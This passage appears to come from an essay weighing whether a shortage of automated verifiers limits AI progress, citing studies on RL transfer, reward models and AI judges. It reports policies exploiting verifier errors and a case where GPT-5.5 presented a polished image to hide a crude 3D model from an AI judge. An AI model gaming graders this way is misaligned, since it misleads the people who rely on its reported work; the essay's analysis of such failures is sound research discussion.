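Training experiments show that practice can improve a model considerably. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. After roughly 13,800 attempts in total, it scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with a published score of 67.4% before this training. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells such tasks, but the gain is large and also appeared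 on five other benchmarks.

However, practice may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has from pretraining, which needs no verifier because the model learns by predicting text. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers before and after it was trained on mathematics, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After training, the model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24 before.

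In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) likewise reports that training on mathematics, code and science transfers well because pretraining covers them heavily, whereas training on abstract logic, which pretraining covers sparsely, brings little benefit in other domains.

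If practice mainly draws out what pretraining supplied, better pretraining could improve fuzzy skills without new verifiers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits the combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much practice contributed. The premise is well supported for recent gains in programming but much less certain for general ability.

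### How strict the verifier has to be

Practice at this scale rules out human graders, since the earlier example of one pass through 10,000 prompts needed 3.2 million judgements. That volume is a good reason to require a verifier to be fast and inexpensive. Training will also push the policy to exploit the verifier's errors, and how hard the verifier has to be to exploit depends more on how long training lasts.

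In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. They scored some copies' answers against an answer key and others' with a reward model that was not given the correct answers. The last two columns of the table show results from tests of open-ended conversation, in which a language model compares each answer with another model's.

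| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat, where the reward was not a strict check, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. But each run took only about three hours on eight processors. Gao and colleagues' curves, in which quality rises before it falls, suggest that a reward model can work well in a short run and fail in a long one. Developers who want to keep training for months need a reward that is harder to exploit.

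A task can also seem to lack a verifier when it actually lacks decent attempts. In the LessWrong experiment, 12 models each tried to reproduce a test from the paper that introduced debate. In the test, two players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that sees only six of them, and one player argues for the wrong digit. The post's author wrote 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

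GPT-3 got lost almost immediately. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the game, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the difficult parts. Some later attempts looked right but were missing a minus sign, which turned the liar into an ally. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts largely succeeded. The list of requirements showed improvement from GPT-3.5 onward, while a pass/fail check would have shown almost none until GPT-5.

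The author concludes that the obstacle in 2023 was the quality of the attempts, and that people may be making the same mistake about fuzzy tasks now. This warning is useful because a lack of visible progress doesn't prove that a verifier is missing. But the paper dates from 2018, so someone could have written the 14 requirements before any of these models existed. Experts would disagree about which requirements a research proposal should meet, and better attempts won't settle that disagreement.

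Partial credit makes some verifiers useful earlier in training. Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the share of requested checks that a program passed, or to zero if the program broke something that used to work. On one benchmark of new software features, half of the untrained model's failed attempts passed at least 86% of the target tests. A pass/fail reward would have given them the same score as programs that did nothing.

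### Transfer from checkable tasks

Yin and colleagues' experiment also tests transfer directly. On AlpacaEval, training on mathematics with an answer key produced 45% of the gain from training on chat, and on Arena-Hard it produced 71%. A good deal transferred, but training on more checkable prompts didn't close the gap. Another team trained a model on 46 times as many checkable prompts, from many subjects, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

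Both percentages could be misleading. The untrained model had not been taught to follow instructions, so part of its improvement may have come just from learning to give a complete, organised answer. A model that already does this would have less to gain from training on mathematics. The language model that judged the conversations may also score some of the same features highly as the reward model does, which would raise the scores of the copies trained with that reward model. On Arena-Hard, the advantage of chat training remained after correcting for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8), so style alone probably doesn't explain it.

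Whether training on mathematics improves performance on other tasks also depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The researchers explain this with a theoretical model of reinforcement learning in which training removes some strategies and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged.

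Suppose a model faces a new problem and uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and its training favoured A and B equally. In the idealised limit, C disappears and B's share becomes

30 / (50 + 30) = 37.5%

If only B solves the new problem, the model's success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, assuming the model always carries out B correctly. If only C solves it, the rate falls from 20% to zero. Real training doesn't remove strategies this cleanly, and the theory assumes a fixed list of them. But the theory shows how practice on checkable tasks could make a model worse at fuzzy ones. For example, the model might stop gathering several kinds of evidence because a single calculation had always been enough.

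Several other positive results concern transfer between checkable domains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested transfer between four domains with verifiable rewards, including mathematics, code and database queries. Training in one domain improved the guaranteed minimum performance in another for nine of the twelve pairs. But one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well as others.

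Mehta and colleagues give a more promising reason to expect transfer to fuzzy tasks. They read paired attempts by the trained and untrained models at problems that only the trained model solved. The untrained model had dropped requirements, tested only the cases its program already handled, broken existing features or trusted an unchecked assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes, and a lawyer or an analyst could make similar ones. An earlier project by the same group trained a model on office work, without any software engineering, and raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. But the argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from code to office work, which that project didn't test.

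Developers' behaviour suggests that they don't expect enough transfer. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that companies sell environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A person doesn't need to rehearse every program before starting a job, so he takes developers' spending on these environments as a sign that models generalise poorly. He considers the reply that it may be more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it at work, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company.

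### What happened when agents tried open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no answer key. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including an extension, and $3,000 of model usage to answer each question. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

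The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with help only on things like a software bug and a rewrite for readability. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the original authors', but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and wrote up the negative results. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none exist.

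This fits the idea that models learn what verifiers reward and little else. The same group had earlier given an agent a similar setup, and it built and released an iPhone app on its own. But several of the research agents' failures involved things that a short script could check. Both papers broke the nine-page limit. The agents spent less than half of their budget, despite encouragement to use it, and ignored rules about how long to explore before choosing an approach. A missing verifier can't easily explain these failures, but too little practice on week-long projects or poor handling of long instructions might.

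Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They tried to limit these problems by publishing the reviews and repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways but did find realistic data. The result is good evidence that engineering skill wasn't enough for these questions in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about why.

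### Progress on professional work

If skill barely transferred and verifiers for fuzzy work were missing, models should improve slowly at professional work that has no simple test. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of the same name that tests models on such work, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. People compare each model's result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the model succeeds if a client would accept its work as at least equally good.

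The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model, Claude Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If every unscored project counted as a failure, the rate would be 14.6%.

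This is fast progress on work that no program can reliably grade. It doesn't show that practice at programming transferred, because developers also buy environments for office work and train against rubrics. The newer models also had better software around them, including a critic that inspected each result and sent it back for revision. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tasks in this and similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The harder part of many jobs is working out what the task should be.

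Progress is also uneven within professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that GPT-6 Astra gained about 90 Elo points over GPT-5.6 Sol on projects that would take people several weeks. That lead means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. But Astra lost about 45 points on a version of GDPval, which means winning about 44%. It took 24 turns per task there, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have done less work rather than lost ability.

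Together, these results count against the claim that skill on fuzzy tasks hardly improves without strict verifiers. They don't show how much of the improvement carried over from checkable tasks and how much required separate work.

### Whether AI can build the missing verifiers

Reed thinks automated researchers couldn't build the missing verifiers from inside a data centre, for two reasons. They couldn't evaluate success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some of the information they would need doesn't exist until people act. The value of a new product depends on what millions of customers do when they see it, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He presents this as an application of the economist Friedrich Hayek's ideas about markets.

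This argument is persuasive for elections, wars and product launches. It is much weaker for a legal memo or a floor plan, which an expert can judge without waiting for a market. Most fuzzy tasks in benchmarks are like the memo and the floor plan, and for them the question is whether an automated judge can stay accurate as the models it grades improve.

The Remote Labor Index provides a good test. It built an AI judge that opens each project in the right software, and set the judge's threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched that of human evaluators. It then applied the judge to two newer models.

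| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted only about 3% of the earlier models' work, so it can have accepted at most about 3% of their bad work. It must have accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work and at least 11% of Opus 4.8's. Its false positive rate therefore rose at least three- or fourfold in one generation, although neither model had trained against it. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was a crude, untextured block, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

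The Center for AI Safety still considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, because it ranked the models almost correctly. But training requires the judge to rank several attempts by one model at the same task, and ranking different models well doesn't show that it can.

A newer judge might have caught the fake picture, since Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger verifier was much harder to exploit. But they held the policy's size fixed while improving the verifier, and the Remote Labor Index did roughly the reverse. A more informative experiment would improve the policy and verifier together over several generations and measure false credit in each. If false credit fell, AI progress would ease the shortage of verifiers by itself.

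The verifier has some advantages over the policy. It can use a reference answer, run tools and spend longer on each attempt, and developers can give it a critic. But the policy makes thousands of attempts and needs only one kind of mistake to get past the verifier. An experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows both strengths and weaknesses in a verifier. In it, two agents ran an AI reviewer on their own drafts. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds. But it mixed the fatal objections with minor ones, and mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one.

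AI can already take over much of the building work. *UI-Mate*, for example, automates the construction of its tasks and checks. A reader replying to Patel's essay goes further, suggesting that a large group of AI agents could talk to customers, discover which skills the agents lack, and put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work on environments that teach those skills. The agents might still need a thousand times more data than a person to learn each skill, but they could learn it faster by gathering that data in parallel. The reader accepts that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars.

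The premise holds best for tasks whose results can only come from the outside world. It also holds, for now, where models' mistakes are getting harder for automated judges to detect. For tasks where an expert can recognise good work by inspecting it, verification looks more like a temporary difficulty. Meta's experiments with AI-built benchmarks suggest that people will still decide what is worth testing after they stop writing the tests.

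### Compute, data and sample efficiency

Verifiers are one of several candidates for the bottleneck, and spending gives one rough way to compare them. If a developer can buy as much of each input as it wants at a steady price, it will keep buying until the last dollar spent on each one brings the same progress. The effect of having 10% more of an input is then proportional to what the developer already spends on it.

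Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on R&D compute at about $19 billion. If a developer had both that budget and the $1 billion environment budget that Anthropic discussed, 10% more compute would speed its progress about 19 times as much as 10% more environments. Anthropic is smaller, so its ratio is probably lower, and the comparison leaves out environments that developers build themselves. Even so, by this measure compute seems to limit progress more than environments do.

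The calculation fails if developers can't buy as many good verifiers as they want. Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", and one founder told them that the difficulty of making tasks to the required standard held back the company's revenue. When supply is limited in this way, an extra verifier would be worth more than its price suggests. Compute and verifiers also depend on each other, because extra compute used on bad tasks is partly wasted.

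Mehta and colleagues' experiment suggests that good tasks can be worth far more than they cost. At the usual $200 to $2,000 each, 1,700 tasks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million, which is very little for gains of 5 to 20 points on a trillion-parameter model. But the experiment was a single training run, so it can't show how much of the gain would have come from more compute and ordinary tasks. A developer with the leading model would probably gain less because it would already have trained on many similar tasks.

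Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that suggests compute is the bottleneck. Ord compared published results for OpenAI's o-series models and concluded that total reinforcement-learning compute would have to grow about a millionfold to give a boost similar to that of one GPT generation. If that were right, new verifiers would help mainly by making each attempt more informative. The estimate deserves little weight on its own, because it relies on a few charts for models that newer ones have long surpassed, and a small set of well-made tasks has since produced large gains.

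Yin and colleagues found that performance in mathematics and code made most of its gains with the first 1,000 chat prompts, while conversation kept improving as the researchers added more. We would expect this if a shortage of open-ended practice were limiting open-ended skill. However, training steps rose in proportion to the number of prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from compute.

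Data and verifiers are hard to separate in Reed's argument, because a complete record of a negotiation, for example, would contain both the steps to imitate and the result to check. He says that most work leaves no such record, and that making models learn more from each example won't help when there are no examples. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that closing a round of startup funding has no equivalent of the website where programmers share code.

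Zero is probably too pessimistic for most jobs, though. New employees learn from a manager's comments, a client's complaints and their own mistakes, and an AI system could get the same feedback once a company puts it to work. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal this way and the next thousand much less. If he is right, a moderate amount of deployment would supply much of what Reed says is missing.

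### If models learned as people do

Patel's main objection is to the whole approach of training models on thousands of prepared tasks. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't imminent. He thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years, with gradual progress before then.

How efficiently a model learns affects the need for a verifier because it changes the cost of feedback. Experts would charge about $8 million for the 3.2 million judgements in the earlier example. If a model could learn equally well from a hundredth as many, they would charge $80,000 and could do the grading themselves. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would still need feedback, but the feedback wouldn't have to be automatic, which would remove most of the reason for building a verifier.

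Better sample efficiency is therefore a substitute for verifiers, and a developer short of either should value the other more. But sample efficiency doesn't help with mistakes that the experts can't see, and it would help only a little where results take years to arrive.

Reed doubts that AI researchers could invent such a learner in isolation, because they would need varied real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. But a developer can check part of this by withholding a programming language, a game or a branch of mathematics from training, then measuring how quickly a model learns it. It is still unclear whether a method that learns those quickly would also learn to negotiate or choose research projects, which is the transfer problem again.

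### Shaping, slowing and blocking

The weakest claim, that verifiers shape which skills advance first, requires just that skills transfer only partially between domains and that new checks take some time to build. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where a program compares the answer with a key, while the best result on the freelance projects is 15.8%. These tests differ in more than verifiability, since mathematics happens almost entirely in text and the freelance work requires a model to operate design and video software. But Yin and colleagues kept the model and the algorithm the same, and found that changing the prompts and the reward determined whether conversation improved a little or a lot.

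A shortage of verifiers slows overall progress only if developers also can't get around it cheaply by spending on something else. For fuzzy skills, they probably can't fully do so today, or they would have less reason to buy so many environments. For overall progress, the answer depends largely on how much frontier development relies on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified measurements, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If it relies mostly on improving measurements, AI systems could speed it up without good judgement, and the efficiency gains would spread to other skills.

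People who agree about today's models disagree sharply about this. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how learning works. The reader replies that it would only have to speed up ordinary research, so that 5 to 15 years of remaining work might take 1 to 3. An agent that runs experiments well but gives up on good ideas too early, like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, could still be useful to a person who chooses the ideas. The speed of AI research would then depend partly, at least for a while, on how many good human researchers there are to direct it.

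A true block would require transfer to stay near zero, automated judges to stop improving, and real-world use to yield too little feedback to learn from. Reed doesn't claim this. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a slow process of deployment and data collection, and thinks that within 50 years it will almost certainly have left a world that doesn't look remotely normal. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance work is also hard to reconcile with a general block on fuzzy skills, though it isn't evidence about tasks whose results take decades or that nobody can judge.
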